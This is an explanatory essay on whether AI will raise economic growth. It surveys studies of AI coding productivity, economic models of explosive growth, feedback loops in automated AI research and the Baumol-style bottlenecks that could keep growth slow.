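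App use is an imperfect measure of value because people have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace a worse one without raising total use. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could appear. Within those limits, only a small part of the large gains in programming reaches users.

An earlier generation of tools had smaller effects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6 percent. This gain was modest and went mainly to experienced developers, though adoption on that scale would look transformative in a survey of AI use. The method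 can miss AI-written code that people have edited heavily, and it measures contributions rather than finished products.

Only a randomised experiment can fully separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing AI for some tasks and banning it for others. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, although the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR's follow-up suggested that AI now sped up returning developers, but the margin of error included no effect. Many developers also refused to give up AI for tasks they cared about, which made the comparison unreliable. The first trial is still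 a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

Companies report a similar gap. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide operating profit. That figure predates the coding agents of 2026. Productivity can also rise without raising profit. If every insurer cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them all to lower their prices, which benefits customers but leaves profits unchanged.

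### Is the lost output late or gone?

The gap between activity and output could be a delay, in which case the gain will arrive later. Companies may need time to hire reviewers, redesign their testing and finish the larger projects that AI has encouraged them to start. Users also need time to find new apps. The gap could instead come from a lasting limit, such as the number of changes a person can check in a day. Writing code faster would then add less and less to finished software.

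Comparing the generations of tools gives some evidence for a limit. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, so releases rose by about 2.8 percent for every 10 percent rise in commits. With all three kinds of tool, releases rose by only about 1.7 percent for the same rise in commits. Better tools still increased the number of releases, but a smaller share of the extra work reached release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so extra code is a poor substitute for people to check it. Delay could explain part of the pattern, since developers have had less time to finish what they began with the newest agents.

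The estimate also describes how people and AI divided the work up to early 2026. If AI's code needed less checking, or people trusted AI to check it, the main obstacle would move to a later stage, such as deciding what to build or finding customers. Demirer and colleagues expect future gains to depend on such changes and on how quickly AI spreads through the later stages. They say their data cannot distinguish poor quality in new apps from slow discovery by users.

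Following the same developers for longer would show which explanation accounts for more of the loss. If the loss is mostly delay, releases should keep rising for developers whose coding activity has already levelled off, even with the same tools. If it is mostly a limit, their releases should level off too, and rise again only when someone finds a faster way to review the work.

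## How could AI raise the growth rate itself?

Slow adoption delays gains from AI, but growth stays higher only if AI keeps producing new ones. It could do so in two ways. AI systems and robots could replace workers, so that companies could buy labour as they now buy machines. AI could also do research, so that knowledge grows faster. Either route could lead to a one-off gain, a lasting rise in the growth rate or growth that keeps accelerating, depending on how much each gain helps produce the next.

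### Labour that money can buy

An economy can build more capital out of its own output, but its number of workers depends mostly on births and migration. Economists therefore call capital accumulable and labour non-accumulable. This difference is why capital deepening runs out. If bakeries keep adding ovens, for example, there are fewer bakers to work with each one. If AI and robots could do the bakers' work, a company could buy them along with the ovens, and twice as many of both would make twice as much bread.

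Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth from accumulable labour. One is how fast an AI workforce could expand. Suppose technology stands still and every dollar invested in AI workers and their equipment yields $1.50 of output a year. An economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output then grows by 30 percent a year (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3). It can keep growing at that rate because each new dollar invested is as productive as the last. Growth would be explosive but would not accelerate, so this is a very steep version of path B.

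These round numbers are close to their own estimates. They put the cost of matching a human brain's computing power at about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, they calculate, American growth would exceed 30 percent if the country saved at least 20 percent of its output. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and some East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

The estimate for the brain could be ten times too low. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and by the same formula the country would have to save its entire output. Hardware prices have halved about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would offset the error in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots. A spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, and giving every AI worker one would raise the required saving rate above 80 percent. Many AI workers would need no robot, and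 mass production could make robots cheaper, but the argument is much stronger for desk work than for the whole economy.

Another difficulty is that each person would have to consume far more, because AI workers would raise output while the human population stayed about the same size. When a country's population and factories both double, output also doubles, but no one becomes richer. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would require an enormous increase in output but no new technology. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI did not also speed up research.

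Their second reason depends on research. A larger economy can pay for more research as well as more workers and machines, so doubling its workers and machines eventually more than doubles output. The growth rate then keeps rising, as on path C.

The remaining reason is a burst of automation. If AI took over 90 percent of tasks almost for free and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output would rise a hundredfold once people and equipment had moved to the other tasks. Over ten years, that would be growth of 58 percent a year; over twenty, it would be 26 percent, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. Either way, it would be a one-off gain. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments, partly because it treats AI as infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over, whereas they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100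 million simulated workers.

### Nine objections

They also rate nine reasons why AI that can replace people at most tasks might still not cause explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Worldwide limits are hard to maintain as AI gets cheaper | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about a thousandfold | Unlikely |
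| Automation takes many decades | It would probably take 40 years at most | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to control | This would probably keep too few tasks in human hands | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP show no strong bias | Unlikely |
| Research becomes much harder | A growing AI workforce could be enough | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human services | The preference would have to cover too much of the economy | Very unlikely |
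| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | They did not make labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. Nine such ratings are compatible with even odds because small risks add up. The risks also overlap, since several of these obstacles would be harder to get around if large numbers of AI workers turned out to be less useful than the models assume.

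The replies on regulation and capital are among the weaker ones. On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans until Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. This precedent is less applicable to AI because data centres are harder to smuggle than blueprints, as they partly acknowledge. On capital, the best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. Explosive growth would require twice that peak, and no country has ever built factories and power stations that quickly.

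An obstacle can also prevent explosive growth but still leave growth faster than normal. If automation raised world output 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, output would grow about 12 percent a year.

### Ideas get harder to find

The second route starts with research. Economists describe it with an idea production function:

new knowledge per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and A is the stock of knowledge, which here stands for TFP. θ (theta) measures how productive research is in general. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus did for physics, and negative if researchers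 have already made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that φ is negative. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Their estimate for the American economy is close to λ = 1 and φ = −2, the values used in the examples below.

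With these values, doubling the stock of knowledge cuts what the same researchers discover each year to a quarter. A quarter as much new knowledge, added to a stock twice as large, means that the growth rate falls to one eighth. Dividing the equation by A gives the same result:

growth rate of knowledge = θ × R / A³

For growth to stay constant, research effort (R) must rise as fast as the cube of knowledge (A³). Knowledge can therefore grow by 2 percent a year only if research effort grows by about 6 percent a year.

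### A better research tool can still give a one-off gain

Suppose AI suddenly makes every researcher twice as productive, and research effort continues to grow by 6 percent a year. This doubles θ, and the growth of knowledge jumps from 2 to 4 percent. But researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, so growth starts to fall.

| Years after θ doubles | Growth of knowledge | Knowledge compared with no AI |
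|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 1.19 |
| 30 | 2.2% | 1.22 |
| Long run | 2.0% | 1.26 |

Growth returns to 2 percent once A³ has doubled, because the doubled difficulty then cancels out the doubled productivity. Knowledge, A, ends up 1.26 times as high as it would otherwise have been, since 1.26 is the cube root of 2.

So an invention in the method of invention, which Baily and colleagues expect to raise growth for a long time, may produce only a one-off gain. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) similarly finds, in a related model, that devoting more of the economy to research mainly raises the level of output, while long-run growth depends on population growth.

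The tool would have a lasting effect if it kept improving. If θ doubled every ten years, knowledge would grow about 2.3 percentage points a year faster for as long as the doublings continued. The outcome then depends on where the improvements come from and whether they too become harder to find.

### When research effort rises with knowledge

AI could also let research effort respond to its own results. Suppose that R rises with knowledge as A^k. If k is 1, doubling knowledge doubles research effort, and if k is 2, it quadruples it. Substituting A^k for R in the idea production function gives:

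new knowledge per year = θ × A^(λk + φ)

Growth accelerates when doubling the stock of knowledge more than doubles the new knowledge produced each year. This requires λk + φ to exceed 1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, k must exceed 3. Research effort must then grow more than eightfold each time knowledge doubles, because just maintaining the old growth rate takes eight times as much effort.

Weaker feedback can still raise growth permanently. If human research effort continues to grow by 6 percent a year and AI adds feedback on top, long-run growth is 6 / (3 − k) percent:

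| Feedback from knowledge to research (k) | Long-run growth of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 2.5 | 12% |
| Above 3 | Keeps rising |

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes how this middle case could come about. If AI makes research depend more on computers and less on people, faster growth pays for more computers, which speed up research. Growth settles at a permanently higher rate without exploding. However, the rates for k below 3 last only as long as human research effort keeps growing, and the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for ever. If human research effort stopped growing, those rates would all eventually fall towards zero.

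The economy itself can supply the feedback. Suppose it spends a fixed share of output on research and another on capital, and that AI researchers are available for purchase. A 1 percent rise in TFP raises output by 1 percent. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output further. In the long run:

k = 1 / (1 − β)

Here β measures how strongly output responds to the inputs that money can buy. If money can buy machines but not production workers, β is about one third, which makes k 1.5. If AI and robots raise β above two thirds, k exceeds 3 and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about research rests on this reasoning, with a threshold for β of 0.68. At that value, doubling all the inputs that money can buy raises output by about 60 percent. AI could therefore leave some work to people and still cause an acceleration, if output responded strongly enough to those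 inputs.

### Feedback inside AI research

Building factories and power stations takes years, but a shorter loop could operate inside AI companies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then write still more efficient software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models this loop by setting AI labour equal to computing power times software efficiency. With A now meaning the efficiency of AI software, k is 1, and progress accelerates if λ + φ exceeds 1.

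Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy fall far short of that condition. It could still hold for AI software if good ideas there run out more slowly. The usual test compares how fast efficiency and research effort have grown in the past. While progress is steady, efficiency grows λ / (1 − φ) times as fast as research effort, and this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. For the whole economy, the ratio is one third, because 6 percent more research produces 2 percent more knowledge.

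Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the ratio for AI software is probably above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce far more capable ones within months, without additional chips. But Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the same amount of research may achieve much less when a million AI researchers do it at once than when it is done in sequence, because many experiments depend on earlier results.

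Ord adds that the standard equations leave out a limit on progress, which is the time needed to go once around the loop. If each new generation of AI takes six months to develop, there can be only ten generations in five years, however clever each one is. Progress can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress can still accelerate, as in Path C, where the growth rate doubles every ten years but never becomes infinite.

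*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in several sectors interacts with the wider economy. Better AI software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

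Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves alone can be strong enough together. Under the simplified condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the loops' strengths must add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out by itself, but adding an economic loop of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.2.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that tasks that are slow to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. The simulation starts from an automated software laboratory, which no one has yet built, and a literal singularity is impossible. But it does show that a small amount of automation in other sectors can be enough to accelerate growth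 once software research is fully automated.

### Are the loops strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether an acceleration has already begun. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AI systems doing the research improve.

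They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Gaining one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency. They estimate that efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each point gained raises research effort by more than about 15 percent.

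When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold speed-up over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

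They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also measures only how much faster people work, and labour is just one input to research, so total research effort rose by less. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The article also cites an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs grow at the same rate as before, that estimate lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, which the rough figure of 9 percent exceeds. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion that no acceleration has begun is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that outsiders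 cannot yet measure well.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

The simplest models treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

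Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

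An acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Tadepalli measures each by how many times it doubles when total past research doubles, and both figures must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (margin of error 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both ranges are wide and extend below 1, so either condition could fail.

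An acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an acceleration, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress also determines which way Cunningham and colleagues' calculation comes out, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

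The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI was already sustaining its own acceleration by 2026, while Tadepalli calculates whether it eventually would if recent trends continued. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments. Including that constraint would probably lower the 49 percent figure.

### Why an acceleration in AI software might not spread

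Even a strong software loop can stall. Suppose two steps in training an AI system use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's computing needs to zero would halve the total, and progress would then stall until AI could help with the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary bursts of progress growth spurts. They also cite evidence that many recent improvements in AI software deliver their full benefit only when developers use more computing power. If so, better software would add less and less without more chips.

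Even if the loop continued, the economy might not accelerate with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Programs are quick to test, but testing a new way of running a hospital ward may take months and still give an unclear result. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving its own training software and at similar tasks, such as much of mathematics and programming, while improving slowly elsewhere.

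Faster software progress speeds up economic growth only if further software gains keep adding enough broad capability. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency makes AI 10 percent more useful to businesses, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the doublings came faster and faster, the total gain would never much exceed 20 percent. Tasks that only people can do would further limit the effect on output. So far the effect is small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

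A software acceleration could continue for a while without help from the wider economy, because AI companies can buy chips with their own revenue and investors' money. But it could not last long without that help if progress also required rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Spending that starts at 1 percent of GDP and doubles every year exceeds GDP in the eighth year, unless GDP starts to grow much faster. Local opposition can also block data centres, and it stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

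An acceleration that begins in software could also spread to the rest of the economy. AI systems now need large amounts of data to learn a new kind of work, which is one reason progress outside software may be slow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to improve AI software might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while in use. AI could then learn much faster how to run a warehouse or a law firm.

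## Could the tasks that AI cannot do keep growth slow?

They could, possibly for decades, if the economy cannot do without those tasks and AI takes a long time to learn them. Jones compares such tasks, called weak links, to the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, despite the sophistication of the other parts. Perfecting a fixed set of tasks raises output only once, but machines get better every year and also take over new tasks. Whether growth slows down or speeds up depends on whether machines improve at the tasks they already do faster than they take over new ones.

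### Why fast progress loses its weight

Suppose an economy spends half its money on tasks that machines do and half on tasks that people do. Machines become 10 percent more productive each year and people 1 percent. Growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 5.5 percent. But the machines' work gets cheaper, and if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, customers buy only a little more of it, so their spending shifts to the tasks that people do.

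| Year | Share of spending on machines' tasks | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 23% | 3.1% |
| 30 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 1.4% |

Growth drifts towards 1 percent even though the machines are improving as fast as ever. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. His best-known example was the string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did in Beethoven's day. Concert halls must pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

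Computing shows the other side of Baumol's cost disease. Jones writes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti see this as evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below one. If it were above one, firms would have responded to lower prices by buying so much more computing that its share rose. The rise in the 1990s probably came from new uses for computers, which offset the disease.

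Whole industries can be weak links too. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) propose that American productivity growth has disappointed since the 1970s partly because innovation was concentrated in a few industries, such as electronics. An industry that depends on many suppliers gains less from better chips if its other suppliers don't improve.

Workers can benefit from doing the tasks that AI cannot do. Jones points out that radiologists do much more than read scans, and that there are more of them today than in 2016, and they earn more. Automating three quarters of a job can raise the wage for the remaining quarter. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

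### What past automation contributed

Machines in the real economy constantly take over new tasks, which the table above leaves out. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much this automation has contributed to American growth. The figures here are from their March 2026 draft, which they call preliminary.

In their model, a firm gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. It switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better faster than the worker would have. This leads to a simple equation:

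TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus any other source of TFP growth, such as better products. In American business since 1950, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and machines' share of income averaged 0.35. The baseline works out to about −0.1 percent a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from this faster improvement in machines.

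These results depend on how quickly machines took over tasks, which official statistics do not record. The two economists therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports. They had it list tasks that an industry has always needed and that people could in principle do, then estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

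The calculation also assumes that firms usually automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti support this by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is plausible, but they have not tested it.

The same accounting produced their estimate, mentioned earlier, that 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 depended on automating further tasks. Without further automation, Baumol's cost disease would have set in, and machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent. The 87 percent estimate assumes an elasticity of 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure is 57 percent. With 0.5, it is more than 100 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen without further automation.

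The results are much more sensitive to the ChatGPT estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain almost nothing. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They also put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more in that draft, so the figure has already changed a good deal. The margin of error for the 87 percent figure is unknown, so it is best read as a sign that automation mattered a lot.

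### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They use the idea production function from the previous section, in which ideas get harder to find, and assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with a constant growth rate (15 percent in Jones's slides from May 2026). A 13 percent gain over forty years adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, slightly less than steam added at its peak.

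In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, the hypothetical rate if every industry already improved like computers. It passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The May slides call this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and present a faster version, in which growth rises from 4.7 to 13 percent.

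Feedback accelerates growth in both simulations, and its strength explains why one explodes and the other does not. Jones and Tonetti call this strength Φ (phi, but a different quantity from the φ in the idea production function). In the long run:

growth of output per person = Φ × growth of total output

Total output grows as fast as output per person and population together. If n is population growth, solving the equation gives:

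growth of output per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

The first simulation represents a continuation of the past. Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, so growth per person eventually reaches 19 percent, almost ten times today's rate, though the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to Φ. It would be 9 percent with Φ at 0.90, and growth explodes with Φ at 1 or above. In the second simulation Φ is about 2, but the explosion still takes forty years because people continue to do some of the essential tasks for most of that time.

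Jones warns that AI's harms could arrive sooner than its benefits, because a system that needs every part to work is easy to break. AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack the financial system long before it could run the rest of the economy.

### Three endings that look alike

We can't infer from the past pace of automation whether machines will take over the last remaining tasks, so Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three different endings. The long-run growth rates below are for the first simulation.

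| What happens to human tasks | Machines' share of income | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| People keep 3% for ever | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36% | Rises towards 19% |

In the second ending, machines do 97 percent of tasks with almost unlimited productivity, yet growth falls to a quarter of today's rate. Growth today depends on machines taking over new tasks. Once they have taken over all the tasks they can, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the rest. Output stays far higher than before, so this is a very large one-off gain, spread over more than a century.

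Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

In the first simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. An economist in the 2080s who saw growth rising slowly could not tell from that whether an explosion was coming. Looking at which tasks still could not be automated would be more useful.

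### Does the model leave out AGI?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, using Jones and Tonetti's work as the example. Many people who work on AI expect machines that can learn any task. A model based on seventy years of automation by technologies such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets might rule out such machines by assumption.

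The model does allow for them, since machines do everything in the first ending. But the historical data determine when that happens. Even the simulation that breaks with the past takes its speed from the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Bayesian Investor, who expects general AI to take over the remaining tasks much sooner, argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another. This has not yet had much effect on the data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

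This view requires a large break with the old trend. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1 percent by 2040, machines would have to take over about 16 percent of the remaining tasks every year, nearly ten times the historical rate. Data that end in 2023 can neither support nor rule out such a jump, so the first simulation is a projection for a world without AGI and offers little evidence about how likely AGI is.

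The blogger also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is correct within the model, where output then grows with the number of machines and their productivity. In practice, some slow steps involve very little labour, such as getting permission for a power line or waiting for the results of a clinical trial. The blogger accepts that energy would probably limit growth after 2030, and a shortage of electricity can hold back output just as a shortage of workers can.

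### Would robots follow quickly?

Cognitive work is only part of the economy, so fast growth also requires machines that can do physical work. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general labour around the end of this decade, and thinks this forecast explains nearly all of the disagreement with Jones about growth. The blogger argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering.

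The post supports this with two research projects on robot dexterity. They show that software can make up for some limits of clumsy hardware, but robots that succeed in a laboratory are still far from being able to rewire an old house. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005. Driving may be unusually slow to automate, though, because crashes do so much damage and developers started with much weaker AI. Robots that learn many tasks at once could spread faster.

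Manufacturers would also have to build the robots. Even if a robot could match a human electrician in 2030, building the first million would take motors, batteries and factories, and a million is less than 1 percent of the American workforce. Such robots by 2030 would suggest that the second simulation underestimates what machines can do, but the blogger's forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 also requires industry to expand very fast.

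### How essential is each task?

Jones and Tonetti take their elasticity of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues of many such studies suggests an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates. When wages rise, firms buy less of the tasks that people do and automate some of them. The studies capture both responses, but the elasticity between tasks covers only the first.

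The main argument for a higher elasticity is that substitution becomes easier over time. A restaurant that needs waiters this year can switch to self-service over thirty years, and some of its customers can switch to ready-made meals, so the economy needs less waiting at tables even if no one invents a robot waiter. Manufacturers took decades to redesign factories around electric motors, and studies that follow firms for a few years could miss such changes. However, computers' share of income has been falling for more than twenty years, long enough for a great deal of redesign. This is evidence that the elasticity is below one even over long periods, but it covers only one input and does not show whether the value is 0.3 or 0.7.

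The difference matters a great deal for the long run. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for the strength of feedback:

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

In the first simulation, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and total output grows by 3 percent. With these values, an elasticity (σ) of 0.3 puts Φ just below 1. Raising σ to 0.5 puts Φ at about 1.3, and growth eventually explodes even though AI only continues the old pattern. Lowering σ to 0.1 puts Φ at about 0.8, and long-run growth is about 4 percent. Keeping σ at 0.3 but halving the automation rate reduces long-run growth to about 1.3 percent. The historical evidence is therefore too imprecise to show how growth would evolve if the old pattern continued. It is more informative about speed, since even the much stronger feedback in the second simulation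 needed forty years.

A low elasticity also gives firms a reason to work on the weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they accumulate data. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, because those tasks hold back output. Automation keeps spreading and outweighs Baumol's cost disease, so machines' share of income rises. This works only for tasks that machines can learn from data, and it would not help with tasks that people want a person to do.

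### If people keep only the optional work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so the 3 percent that people keep permanently can hold back everything else. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Restrepo, drops that assumption. It defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is needed for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which is not.

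As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then rises in proportion to computing power and labour. Computing power can expand much faster than the population, so it eventually determines growth. If computing power grew by 20 percent a year, output would eventually grow at close to the same rate. That is a very steep version of path B, and growth would accelerate only if the growth of computing power did.

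People would still have jobs in this economy. Restrepo writes, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it may not be essential for future growth. Computing power would go to more important problems instead. Wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If $8 of computing could replace an hour with a tutor, tutors could not charge much more than $8 an hour. Labour's share of national income would fall towards zero, even if wages did not.

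People could therefore still be working after AGI whether growth was very slow or very fast. Their pay would eventually make up nearly all of national income if their tasks were essential, but would shrink to almost nothing relative to income from computing if their tasks were optional. Kindergarten teaching could fall into either category. It would be a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense if parents insisted on human teachers whatever the price, but supplementary if they readily accepted an alternative.

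Restrepo describes where an economy with AGI would end up but does not predict when it would get there. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that his results apply to a world with abundant computing resources. Chips and electricity would have to become plentiful first, and making them is bottleneck work.

### Bottlenecks in research

Jones and Tonetti's model could also understate how quickly growth accelerates, because it makes the simplifying assumption that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Machines therefore take over scientific work no sooner than plumbing or nursing. The feedback loops inside AI companies would instead begin with AI automating software research years before most other work.

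But research has weak links too. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. Like Jones and Tonetti, he starts from the automated tasks' share of costs. A laboratory might spend a third of its budget on reading, planning and analysis, and the rest on experiments. If AI made the first third free, the laboratory would get only a one-off gain, unless AI also made experiments cheaper year after year. Free cognitive work would likewise bring only a one-off gain in the economy as a whole.

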